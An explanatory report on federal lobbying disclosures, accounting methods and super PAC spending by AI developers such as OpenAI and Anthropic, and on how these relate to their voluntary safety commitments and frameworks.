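# Lobbying and political spending by AI developers and how it relates to their safety commitments

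## What counts as political spending and what counts as a safety commitment

AI developers are companies that train their own general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their political spending is the money they put into lobbying officials and funding groups that campaign in elections. Their safety commitments are public promises about how they will test, secure and limit their systems. Much AI legislation deals with the same subjects as these promises, which raises the question of whether developers that spend more on politics take more care over safety, take less, or whether the two are unrelated.

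A company with its own lobbyists in Washington must report its lobbying spending every quarter, to the nearest $10,000. Safety commitments include no such figure, so a developer can make them without publishing what it spends on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks one well-known set of commitments into 30 checkable items, none of which is a sum of money.

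### Lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 governs federal lobbying in the United States, and the Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) contains most of the working rules. A lobbying contact is a communication with a "covered official", on a client's behalf, about legislation or policy. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, agency heads and other top appointees, and senior military officers. Most career civil servants are not covered, so a developer that briefs career scientists at a federal agency has made no lobbying contact. A person becomes a lobbyist by making more than one contact for a client and spending at least 20 per cent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months.

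A company that employs in-house lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and must then file a lobbying report (form LD-2) within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report gives a good-faith estimate of the company's total lobbying spending, including salaries, overheads and the time of people who are not lobbyists. A chief executive's trip to Washington to see a senator therefore adds to the total, even though the form does not name the executive.

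Lobbying firms file a separate report for each client that pays them more than $3,500 in a quarter. A client with in-house lobbyists must also include the firm's fees in the total it reports. If the client has no in-house lobbyists, only the firm files a report.

Member companies fund trade associations, which lobby in their own name and file their own reports. A member that files reports must ask the association what share of its dues pays for lobbying and add that amount to its own total. The association names a member as an affiliate only if the member contributes more than $5,000 to the association's lobbying in a quarter and takes an active part in directing it. Paying dues and attending the annual meeting do not count as taking an active part.

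These overlaps make it easy to count the same money twice. In one quarter, an invented developer, Northfold, spends $300,000 on its own lobbyists, $120,000 on a hired firm and $30,000 on the lobbying share of its dues. Northfold correctly reports $450,000. The firm also reports the $120,000, and the association's total includes the $30,000. Anyone who adds up the three filings will count $600,000 of Northfold's money, which is $150,000 more than it spent.

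Filers must also list general issue codes, the specific issues and bills they worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and their lobbyists' names. They don't have to state which side they took or how much they spent on each subject. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant*, a blog post written at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, cites a report for the last quarter of 2024 on $60,000 that Microsoft paid to one lobbying firm. A single entry covers artificial intelligence, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the liability of online platforms, and other entries cover antitrust and patents, so readers can't tell from the report how much of the money was spent on AI.

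Totals are not strictly comparable between companies either, because a company may use the tax code's definition of lobbying instead of the Act's. If it does, it must include what it spent on lobbying state and local officials and on trying to influence the public, so two developers doing the same things can report different totals.

The reports that companies file seem fairly sound. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, checks a sample every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 per cent of lobbying reports. But the statute does not require GAO to look for organisations that never registered or to check whether filers reported all their lobbying, so the estimate reveals little about how much influence goes unreported.

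### Election spending

Corporations may not give their own funds to federal candidates. According to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, they can pay the running costs of a corporate political action committee (PAC). The money the PAC gives candidates must come from people associated with the company, such as its employees. An established PAC with enough donors and recipients may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More*. These limits make a corporate PAC a minor way for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on politics.

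Super PACs are a major channel for political spending. The FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)* defines them as committees that may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other PACs to pay for independent political activity, chiefly advertisements for or against candidates. They may not give to candidates, coordinate with them or accept money from federal contractors, so a developer that holds a federal contract cannot contribute its own funds to a super PAC.

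Both kinds of PAC disclose their donors and their spending to the FEC. This year every PAC reports monthly or quarterly, and one that pays for independent advertisements may also have to report them within 24 or 48 hours, according to the FEC's *Supplemental filing information for PACs and parties (2026)*. These fast reports cover spending, so the public learns quickly which candidate a super PAC is helping, but it learns more slowly who the donors are. Under the FEC's *General election report notice for monthly filing PACs and parties (2026)*, the last regular report before November's election covers the period to 14 October, and the next is due on 3 December. A donor who gives to a monthly-filing super PAC in late October can therefore stay unknown until a month after the vote.

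Lobbying law requires registered organisations and each of their lobbyists to file a contribution report (form LD-203) by 30 January and 30 July each year. The report lists gifts of $200 or more to federal candidates, party committees and politicians' own PACs, which makes it a small cross-check on PAC records. It also covers payments to presidential inaugural committees and library foundations, which a search of PAC records would miss.

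Political money often can't be traced past a 501(c)(4) group, a non-profit "social welfare" organisation. Such a group may spend on elections or give to super PACs so long as elections are not its primary purpose. The Campaign Legal Center says people have often read this to mean that elections must account for less than half of its spending. The group files an annual tax return, but it generally need not tell the public who its contributors are, according to the IRS, the US tax authority. Since 2020 it has not had to give their names to the IRS either, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020), though it must keep the names on file in case of an examination. Trade associations have the same exemption from giving names to the IRS.

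There is a narrow exception for groups that are not PACs but spend more than $250 on independent advertisements about a federal election. These groups must report the spending to the FEC. After losing a court case, the FEC (2018) told them to also name donors who gave more than $200 for political purposes. A company can still remain anonymous if it gives to the group's general funds and no one can prove it had an election in mind. If the group passes money on to a super PAC, the super PAC discloses the group's name but not the original donor's.

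All of these channels were in use in the campaign for the 2026 midterm elections. The Los Angeles Times reported in June on two networks of super PACs, one linked to OpenAI and the other to Anthropic. The OpenAI-linked network received money from the company's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife, and from a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. The other received money from Anthropic itself, plus millions from donors whose names are not public. Both companies stressed that they are independent of the groups. Counting Brockman's gift as OpenAI's political spending would attribute to the company money it did not give, but ignoring it would make OpenAI look less involved than a rival that happened to give company money. It is sensible to record company money separately from the personal money of founders and investors, and to check whether a finding still holds when the personal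 money is included.

### Influence that no filing records

Some of the most visible attempts to shape AI policy generate no filing. The Act's definition of lobbying activities covers contacts with covered officials and the work that supports them, including research, if it is intended at the time for use in those contacts. A chief executive's essay for the general public on how governments should regulate AI is not included. A grant to a university or think tank whose papers congressional staff later read is also not included, unless someone commissioned the work with lobbying in mind, and outsiders can seldom check that intention.

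Under the Act's standard method, a company that pays for issue advertisements urging citizens to call their representatives must count the cost of planning them but not the fees for placing them, which are usually the larger expense.

This matters most when comparing companies that try to influence policy in different ways. A developer that relies on essays, research grants and briefings for career officials will look less political in the filings than one that hires lobbyists, even if the first has more influence.

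### Commitments, effort and positions

People use "safety" to mean at least three things. A safety commitment is a company's public promise about how it will test, secure, limit or pause its AI systems. Safety effort is the money, staff and computing power the company devotes to safety, and the procedures its people actually follow. A policy position is the company's stance on a particular bill or rule, whether public or private. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI thinks only the federal government should regulate AI, while Anthropic supports state laws such as New York's and California's. These policy positions don't establish how carefully either company tests its own models.

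The main voluntary commitments by AI companies fall into three groups.

- The White House commitments of 2023 are eight promises, among them to have insiders and outsiders probe new models for dangers, to guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to report publicly on what models can do.
- The Seoul commitments of 2024, in full the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, are a further set of voluntary undertakings that companies gave at an international summit in South Korea.
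- Safety frameworks are the companies' own published policies on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards; twelve companies had published one by the time that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed them.

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. xAI is not among the sixteen. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether the signatories kept their promises. The frameworks are more specific, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies hedge important steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". They also caution that a company's documentation may not reflect its practices.

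The frameworks are also no longer purely voluntary. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. A framework from 2024 is therefore better evidence of what a company chose to promise than one it was legally required to publish.

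Northfold, the invented developer, shows how far the three can diverge. In its first year it spends $1.8 million on lobbying, has 400 employees, 40 of them working on safety, and has published no framework. In its second year it doubles its lobbying to $3.6 million and grows to 1,000 employees, 60 of them on safety. It also publishes a framework that promises to withhold any model able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Its chief executive endorses a bill that would require testing for that ability, while a trade association to which Northfold pays dues lobbies to remove the testing clause.

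A researcher who measured Northfold's promises would find that its safety rose with its lobbying, but one who measured the share of its staff working on safety would find the reverse. Its commitments grew from nothing to a detailed promise. Its safety staff grew by half but fell from 10 per cent of the workforce to 6 per cent. Northfold publicly supports the bill, but some of its money is spent opposing it, and its lobbying report would list the bill whether the company lobbied for or against it.

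### Three separate questions

"Are political spending and safety linked?" can mean several things, and the answers need not agree.

One version compares companies at a single point in time to see whether developers that spend more on politics do more or less for safety. A very large company tends to have more lobbyists and more safety researchers than a small one because it has more employees overall. Size is therefore a confounder, a third factor that affects both political spending and safety work and so makes them appear linked.

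Another version of the question is whether a company's safety effort changes as its political spending grows over time. Comparing a company with its own past rules out lasting differences between companies as an explanation. But the industry has been growing fast, and growth can raise both budgets in the same years without either affecting the other. The two versions can give opposite answers. For example, big developers might do more of both than small ones, while within each developer the share of staff working on safety shrinks as lobbying spending rises.

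The hardest question is whether a developer would have done more or less for safety if it had spent less on politics. A company that lobbies successfully for a weaker law can cut back its testing without penalty, so political spending could reduce safety work. The influence could also run the other way, since a company that already pays for expensive tests has a reason to lobby for a law that makes its rivals pay for them too. Knowing which came first would help distinguish these explanations, but the available dates are imprecise. Lobbying totals come out quarterly and non-profits' tax returns annually, while companies mostly choose when, if ever, to publish anything about the size of their safety teams.

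## How much AI developers spend on lobbying, and what the filings leave out

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, a record for both. In the first quarter of 2024, Anthropic had spent $100,000 and OpenAI $340,000. Meta spent far more than either in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million.

The table gives federal lobbying expenses in millions of dollars. It includes Nvidia, a chip maker, because Nvidia lobbies on some of the same bills as the developers.

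| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google | Microsoft | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.38 | at least 0.05 (Q3 only) | 5.1 (Q3 only) | 3.0 (Q3 only) | 2.3 (Q3 only) | no figure |
| 2024 | 1.76 | 0.72 | below its 2025 total | usually over 3 a quarter | at least 8 | 0.64 (probably hired firms only) |
| 2025 | 2.99 | 3.1 | over 26 | over 13 | at least 8 | 6.0 (probably too high) |
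| Q1 2026 | 1.0 | 1.56 | 7.1 | under 3 | at least 2 | 1.29 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.2 | 1.97 | 5.99 | 3.57 | 2.69 | 1.40 |
| Q3 2026 | 1.53 | 2.11 | 5.9 | usually over 3 | at least 2 | 2.15 |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Anthropic (2026) and Nvidia (2026) reported their first-quarter totals directly to Congress. Journalists took most of the later figures from filings. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) covers the second quarter, and Infobae (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) cover the third. Nvidia's second-quarter figure of about $1.40 million is calculated from Infobae's report that the company's spending rose 53.5 per cent to $2.15 million in the third quarter. Meta's first-quarter figure comes from a blog post, Shopifreaks' *Anthropic spent $1.6M on lobbying in Q1 2026, outpacing OpenAI's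 $1M* (2026).

The older figures are less complete. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) covers only one quarter of 2023. Business Standard's *Silicon Valley pours out lobbying, cash & flattery to win over Trump* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gives the 2025 totals for Meta and Google. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, and the minimums for Microsoft are based on that report. Anthropic's quarterly totals for 2024 come from Legilist, a website that republishes filings.

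The figures for OpenAI's quarterly lobbying spending come mainly from Ithildin, an anonymous website that compiles public records, so they need checking. Ithildin's eight quarterly totals up to September 2025 add up to $4.12 million, and it puts the total to the end of 2025 at about $5.01 million. The difference of $890,000 matches OpenAI's own lobbying report for the last quarter of 2025.

Anthropic spent less on lobbying than OpenAI in the first quarter of 2025 ($360,000 against $560,000) but slightly more over the full year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent more than it had in all of 2025.

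Some of this growth comes from issues other than safety rules. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lobbying topics for the first quarter included military procurement and "acceptable use policy", the central issue in its dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces may use its models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which took its models offline and led it to seek urgent negotiations. Any company in that position would probably have lobbied harder, whatever it thought about safety testing.

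Meta's total overstates its spending on AI lobbying because it also covers other issues, on which the company lobbied heavily long before AI policy became a major subject in Washington. According to Axios, its lobbyists worked on children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, among other issues, in the second quarter of 2026. The share of Meta's spending that concerns AI is unknown and may be small, whereas almost everything OpenAI lobbies on concerns AI.

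### One lobbying report, line by line

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025 (line 8). It lists OpenAI OpCo, LLC as both the registrant (line 1) and the client (line 7), so the company is reporting on its own lobbyists rather than a hired firm's, where the two names would differ. The identification numbers on lines 5 and 6 help readers find other reports by the same filer. Lines 9 to 11 have boxes for an amended report, a final report and a quarter without any lobbying. An amended report replaces the original, so anyone adding up totals needs to check that box to avoid counting both. Ithildin marks two of OpenAI's earlier quarters as amended.

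Each report gives a single dollar figure. A lobbying firm enters its income from the client on line 12, and a company with its own lobbyists enters its expenses on line 13. Line 14 records the accounting method. OpenAI entered $890,000 in expenses. A hired firm's report for the same quarter lists $120,000 in income and leaves the expenses line blank (U.S. Senate, 2026). OpenAI signed its report on 20 January 2026, the last day for filing.

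The form then devotes one page to each general issue area. OpenAI filled in three.

| Issue area | Specific issues | Bodies contacted | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer industry | AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright | Senate, House, White House Office | 4 |
| Copyright, patents and trademarks | AI, copyright | Senate, House | 2 |
| Science and technology | AI, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy | Senate, House, White House Office, Commerce Department, Labor Department | 4 |

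It's impossible to tell from this filing how much of the $890,000 was spent on copyright. Dividing the total equally among the three pages, at about $297,000 each, wouldn't isolate copyright spending, because AI is on all three pages and copyright is on two. The lobbyists' names don't help either, because the same two people are listed on every page and filers don't have to report how lobbyists divided their hours among the issues.

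The report also doesn't identify any bill or state which position the lobbying supported. "Copyright" could mean lobbying for stronger protection of authors or for a broader right to train models on their work. The list of government bodies is equally vague, since "U.S. Senate" could mean one conversation with an aide or a hundred meetings with senators.

The remaining lines cover foreign interests, changes of address, lobbyists who have left, issues the company has dropped, affiliated organisations, and any convictions of the lobbyists for offences such as bribery.

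Companies can volunteer more detail. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter covers seven issue areas and lists twelve bills by number. It still gives one spending total for the quarter, and it describes the company's interest in most of the bills with phrases such as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". Counting the bills on each form would make Anthropic look far more active in Congress than OpenAI, but part of the difference comes from how much each company chose to write down.

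Anthropic and Nvidia both listed the AI OVERWATCH Act, an export-control bill, in their lobbying filings for the first quarter of 2026, but neither had to state whether it wanted the bill to pass. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that finding this out requires looking at a company's public positions and other documents.

The form gives more detail about who does the lobbying. For each lobbyist, a company must list any post held as a covered official in the 20 years before the person first lobbied for it. Anthropic's report for the first quarter of 2026 added three lobbyists, all of whom had held such posts. One had been the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had been deputy chief of staff to a House member until January 2026. The spending total alone would not show that the company was buying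 access and experience as well as more hours of work.

### Two ways of defining lobbying

Filers choose one of three accounting methods on line 14 of the form. Method A uses the definitions in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Method B, for certain non-profits, and Method C, for businesses, use definitions from the tax code. Anthropic used Method A for the first quarter of 2026 and Nvidia used Method C. Infobae reports that in the third quarter Anthropic and OpenAI used Method A and Nvidia used Method C.

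Method C totals will often be higher because they include state lobbying and attempts to sway the public, but they can also be lower. The tax code's definition of lobbying, which Method C uses, covers contacts with fewer executive branch officials, according to the Clerk of the House, so a company that mostly lobbies federal agencies could report less under Method C. Outsiders can't convert between the two kinds of total because the form doesn't break them down. GAO's *Federal Lobbying* (1999) examined the effect of these different definitions when filers reported only twice a year.

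In the third quarter of 2026 Nvidia reported $40,000 more than Anthropic, and Infobae ranks it first. That ranking is not reliable, because Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying if Nvidia's total includes even $50,000 of state lobbying and omits no federal contacts that would have been counted under Method A. A difference in method is unlikely to explain Meta's lead of almost $4 million over both companies.

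### The same money counted twice

POGO, a watchdog group whose full name is the Project On Government Oversight, published a much higher total for the third quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put combined spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million. The companies' own reports give:

$1.53 million + $2.11 million + $2.15 million = $5.79 million

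POGO's figure of $7.5 million is $1.71 million higher than the $5.79 million sum of the three totals on the forms. Infobae's explanation, the different accounting methods, can't be right as it stands. The method affects what a company includes in its total, but not what the three reported totals add up to. Accounting methods could explain the gap only if POGO had converted the totals, and the filings don't contain the information needed to do that.

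A more likely explanation is that POGO added the income of hired lobbying firms, which the three companies' own totals already include.

Infobae's figures for Nvidia also seem to count some spending twice. Infobae reports that Nvidia spent $640,000 on lobbying in 2024, although Nvidia's registration as an employer of lobbyists took effect only on 31 March 2025. That figure presumably comes from the reports of lobbying firms that Nvidia hired, which is the correct way to count a company that files no report of its own. But Infobae also puts Nvidia's spending for the first nine months of 2026 at $6.04 million, while Nvidia's own three reports add up to about $4.84 million. Whoever compiled the series seems to have kept adding the firms' income after Nvidia began including it in its own reports.

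If POGO's total is also higher because it includes the income of hired lobbying firms, it should exceed the companies' own reports by about the same proportion as other tallies that add this income. Ithildin openly added it for OpenAI, and Legis1, a website that analyses lobbying disclosures, did so for Anthropic.

| Tally | Own reports ($M) | Published total ($M) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 (Ithildin) | 5.01 | 6.95 | 39% |
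| Anthropic, from March 2023 (Legis1) | 3.92 | 4.94 | 26% |
| Nvidia, January to September 2026 (Infobae) | 4.84 | 6.04 | 25% |
| All three, Q2 2026 (POGO) | 4.57 | about 6.1 | 33% |
| All three, Q3 2026 (POGO) | 5.79 | about 7.5 | 30% |

The second-quarter total in the table is calculated from POGO's finding that spending rose 23 per cent between the two quarters, as POGO did not state the total itself. In both quarters, POGO's excess lies between the lowest and highest of the other three, which fits the explanation well.

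The figures fit double counting but don't prove it. Nvidia's excess of $1.2 million over nine months is about $400,000 a quarter. Firms working for OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to account for the other $1.3 million in the third quarter, more than a third of what those two companies reported. That would be a steep rise, since Anthropic had paid its three main firms a combined $1.02 million by the autumn of 2025, according to Legis1, and the oldest of those contracts dated from March 2023. Anthropic has since hired more firms, so the rise is possible, but POGO has not confirmed the explanation. Adding up the third-quarter reports that name the three companies as clients would settle the matter. If the total is about $1.7 million, POGO counted the money twice.

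The trend POGO found holds in either case. The companies' own reports show combined spending rising 27 per cent from the second quarter to the third, slightly more than POGO's 23 per cent. This error therefore has little effect on measures of change over time, as long as every quarter contains it. It distorts comparisons between companies more, because some developers rely on hired firms more than others do.

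Some of the excess in the Ithildin and Legis1 tallies is real spending. Anthropic's registration as an employer of lobbyists took effect in March 2024, so reports from the lobbying firms it hired are the only record of its earlier lobbying, and leaving them out would make its 2023 spending look like zero. An accurate tally uses a company's own report for each quarter in which it filed one and the hired firms' reports for the other quarters.

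A similar problem may affect a widely repeated figure for OpenAI. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cited a Financial Times report that the company spent $1.8 million in the first half of 2025, but Ithildin's quarterly figures add up to $1.18 million. Later Financial Times coverage, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), supports the lower number. It reported that OpenAI's lobbying nearly doubled to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, which is an 88 per cent increase from $1.18 million but only a 23 per cent increase from $1.8 million. The extra $620,000 could be hired firms' income or a copying error.

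Published totals for Google's parent company, Alphabet, in the first half of 2026 also conflict. Google spent $3.57 million in the second quarter, according to Axios, and less than $3 million in the first, according to Shopifreaks, so its half-year total should be between about $5.6 million and $6.6 million. A much higher figure probably includes something besides Google's own reports. It may include the income of hired lobbying firms, which should be subtracted, or spending by subsidiaries, which should stay in if the subject is the whole group. Under the Clerk's guidance, each subsidiary with its own lobbyists normally registers separately, so a total for Alphabet can properly be larger than one for Google. It is unclear whether firms' income or subsidiaries' spending explains the conflict.

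### How much of all lobbying concerns AI

The totals so far cover six companies' lobbying on all subjects. Some analysts have instead tried to measure AI lobbying by every organisation in Washington, which is harder because the reports don't divide spending by subject.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. They received $37.2 million of this in the last quarter, 38 per cent more than a year earlier. The analysis uses the earnings that lobbying firms report. Firms report one sum per client each quarter, so an analyst must either count the whole sum whenever AI is among the subjects or guess AI's share. Counting the whole sum overstates spending on AI. For example, Microsoft's $60,000 contract from late 2024 would count in full, although it also covered antitrust, patents and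 privacy. But if the figure includes only the earnings of hired firms, it leaves out the salaries of in-house lobbyists, which are probably the larger part of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend. There is no reason to expect this omission to cancel out the overstatement.

Bloomberg News calculated from companies' disclosures that the biggest technology and AI companies spent $109 million on lobbying in 2025, the first time the total passed $100 million, according to Business Standard. That figure covers only those companies but includes every subject they lobbied on, while Bloomberg Government's $130 million covers one subject and all kinds of clients. The two figures overlap, so adding them would count some money twice, and the difference between them is meaningless.

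Counting lobbyists avoids having to divide spending by issue. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists. Such a count can use line 18 of the form, which lists lobbyists by issue area, but it can't distinguish a person who worked on AI all year from one who raised it in a single meeting.

Many of these lobbyists also don't work for AI developers. In 2023, Axios found AI in the lobbying reports of Coca-Cola, Nike and several sports leagues. AARP, which represents older Americans, lobbied on age discrimination by AI hiring tools, and the Recording Industry Association of America lobbied on the use of AI in creative work. The 26 per cent figure is good evidence that AI has become a common subject in Washington, but it is a poor measure of the developers' influence because some of the lobbyists it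 counts work against them.

The Financial Times, as reported by PYMNTS, found that more than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, about the same as a year earlier but almost double the number in 2023. OpenAI's lobbying spending grew by 44 per cent, from $820,000 in the first half of 2024 to $1.18 million in the first half of 2025. The leading developers were spending much more while the number of organisations lobbying on AI had levelled off.

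### Trade association dues

A company's total also includes the part of its trade association dues that pays for lobbying. The form has no separate line for these dues, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the total they make up.

The timing of association dues can also distort quarterly totals. According to slides by the law firm Skadden, companies must report dues in the quarter when they pay them. Suppose Northfold, the invented developer from the previous section, spends $500,000 a quarter on its own lobbyists. In January it pays a year's dues of $1.2 million to an association that devotes 30 per cent of its members' dues to lobbying. Northfold will report $860,000 in the first quarter and $500,000 in each of the other three. Its reported spending falls by 42 per cent in the second quarter, although its lobbyists are doing the same work. Dues may explain part of the drop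 in Meta's total from $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.99 million in the second, but the reports don't show whether they do. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, or using annual totals, removes most of this distortion.

Some industry bodies don't lobby in the legal sense. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to engage with governments on AI policy. Axios reported at the time that the group did not plan to lobby. If it keeps to that, its contacts with officials will produce no lobbying reports, and its members' contributions won't count in their lobbying totals.

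### State capitals and Brussels

OpenAI and Anthropic calculate their federal totals under Method A, which excludes spending on state lobbying. This is a serious gap because California and New York have passed two of the most important American laws on advanced AI. Nvidia's total, calculated under Method C, includes state lobbying but doesn't show how much the company spent on it or in which states.

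In California, companies that employ lobbyists report every quarter to the Secretary of State, while in New York, lobbyists report every two months to the state's ethics commission. Quarterly and two-month periods end together only in June and December, so a study that combined federal, Californian and New York spending would have to use half-year totals. It would also count state spending twice for companies that use Method C, unless it left them out.

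Two groups that monitor lobbyists, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, used the European Union's Transparency Register to estimate how much the technology industry spends on lobbying EU institutions. Il Post's *In Europa nessuno fa lobby come le aziende di tecnologia* (2025) reports that the estimated total rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. The ten biggest spenders in technology spent more than the ten biggest in pharmaceuticals, finance and carmaking combined. Meta spent the most of any company, at €10 million, but it spent more than $26 million on federal lobbying in the United States.

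The number of lobbyists for the industry rose from 699 to 899 over the same two years. Spending per lobbyist rose only slightly, from about €162,000 to €168,000, so most of the increase in total spending came from companies using more lobbyists.

The €151 million includes spending by companies such as Amazon and Apple, and much of the lobbying concerns EU rules on online platforms and competition rather than AI. The European records also show the number of meetings, which American lobbying reports do not. In the first half of 2025 the industry's lobbyists had 146 meetings with European Commission officials and 232 with members of the European Parliament, or about two a day in total.

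## Election spending by AI companies, executives and investors

In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, about seven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. OpenAI says it has given nothing to any super PAC. But its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to a super PAC network that supports lighter regulation, nearly seven times what OpenAI spent on lobbying over the same nine months. How OpenAI's political spending compares with Anthropic's depends largely on whether the Brockmans' donation is counted as OpenAI's.

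### The main networks and donors

The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates from both parties in federal and state races and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network has a main super PAC, an affiliate for each party (American Mission for Republicans, Think Big for Democrats) and a 501(c)(4) group called Build American AI. Building the Future, a super PAC with close links to the network, joined the campaign in its last weeks.

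Four people gave $50 million of the $50.3 million that the main super PAC reported raising in 2025. The Brockmans gave $12.5 million each, according to Gizmodo. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, each gave the same amount, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Andreessen and Horowitz have since doubled their gifts to $25 million each. Other donors include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and Perplexity, an AI search company, which gave $100,000 through a separate entity.

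The network has advertised larger sums than the $75 million its four largest donors have paid. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, and a Bloomberg story republished by NDTV Profit puts its early commitments at $140 million. Unpaid pledges, including a second $25 million from the Brockmans, probably explain some of the difference. Build American AI may have received some of the rest.

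Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It too has a super PAC for each party, plus one that supports both. Its non-profit arm, a 501(c)(4) group called Public First Action, received both of Anthropic's gifts. When Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift, of $20 million, in February, it listed the policies they both supported: transparency about the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks, and no federal preemption of state laws unless Congress passes something stronger. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money.

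A smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, started in June to oppose industry groups such as Leading the Future. In July, some OpenAI staff announced that they would jointly give it over $200,000, so people at OpenAI were funding both sides.

Meta has concentrated on state politics. In 2025 it set up its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry, one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. Tallies that cover only House and Senate races therefore understate Meta's election spending.

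Elon Musk, who controls xAI, put more than $445 million into the midterms, according to Bloomberg, almost four times what Leading the Future and Public First spent combined. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of it supported Republicans in Texas. Musk backed a party across many issues, while the two networks chose candidates with AI legislation in mind.

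### Whose money counts as a company's

Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are the simplest to attribute, because the company gave its own money and announced it. It is less clear what the money could be used for. Anthropic's February announcement did not mention any limit on election use, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the gift as money to back candidates who favour regulation. When Anthropic (2026) announced the second $20 million in July, it said that the group could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate.

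Even a strict condition of this kind may have little effect, because a group can rearrange its other money. Suppose a non-profit plans to spend $40 million on public education and $10 million on elections, and a company then gives it $20 million for education only. The group can keep its education budget at $40 million, move $20 million of other donors' money from education to elections, and spend $30 million on elections without breaking the condition. If a 501(c)(4) group must keep election spending below half of its total spending, as people have often read the rule, the gift also raises this group's legal limit from $25 million to $35 million. The condition restricts the group only if it would otherwise have spent less on education than the company gave.

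In February, CNN's Gold reported on a memo to staff from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*. Lehane told CNN that OpenAI would not give to PACs or 501(c)(4) groups because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, OpenAI said that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity and that the company neither directs the group nor has "visibility into their operations".

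There is evidence that the separation is not so clean. Lehane was one of several people who advised on setting up Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believe he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when asked. In May, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say". The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of the industry, argues that a super PAC conceived by OpenAI's political strategist and funded by its president is doing the company's bidding.

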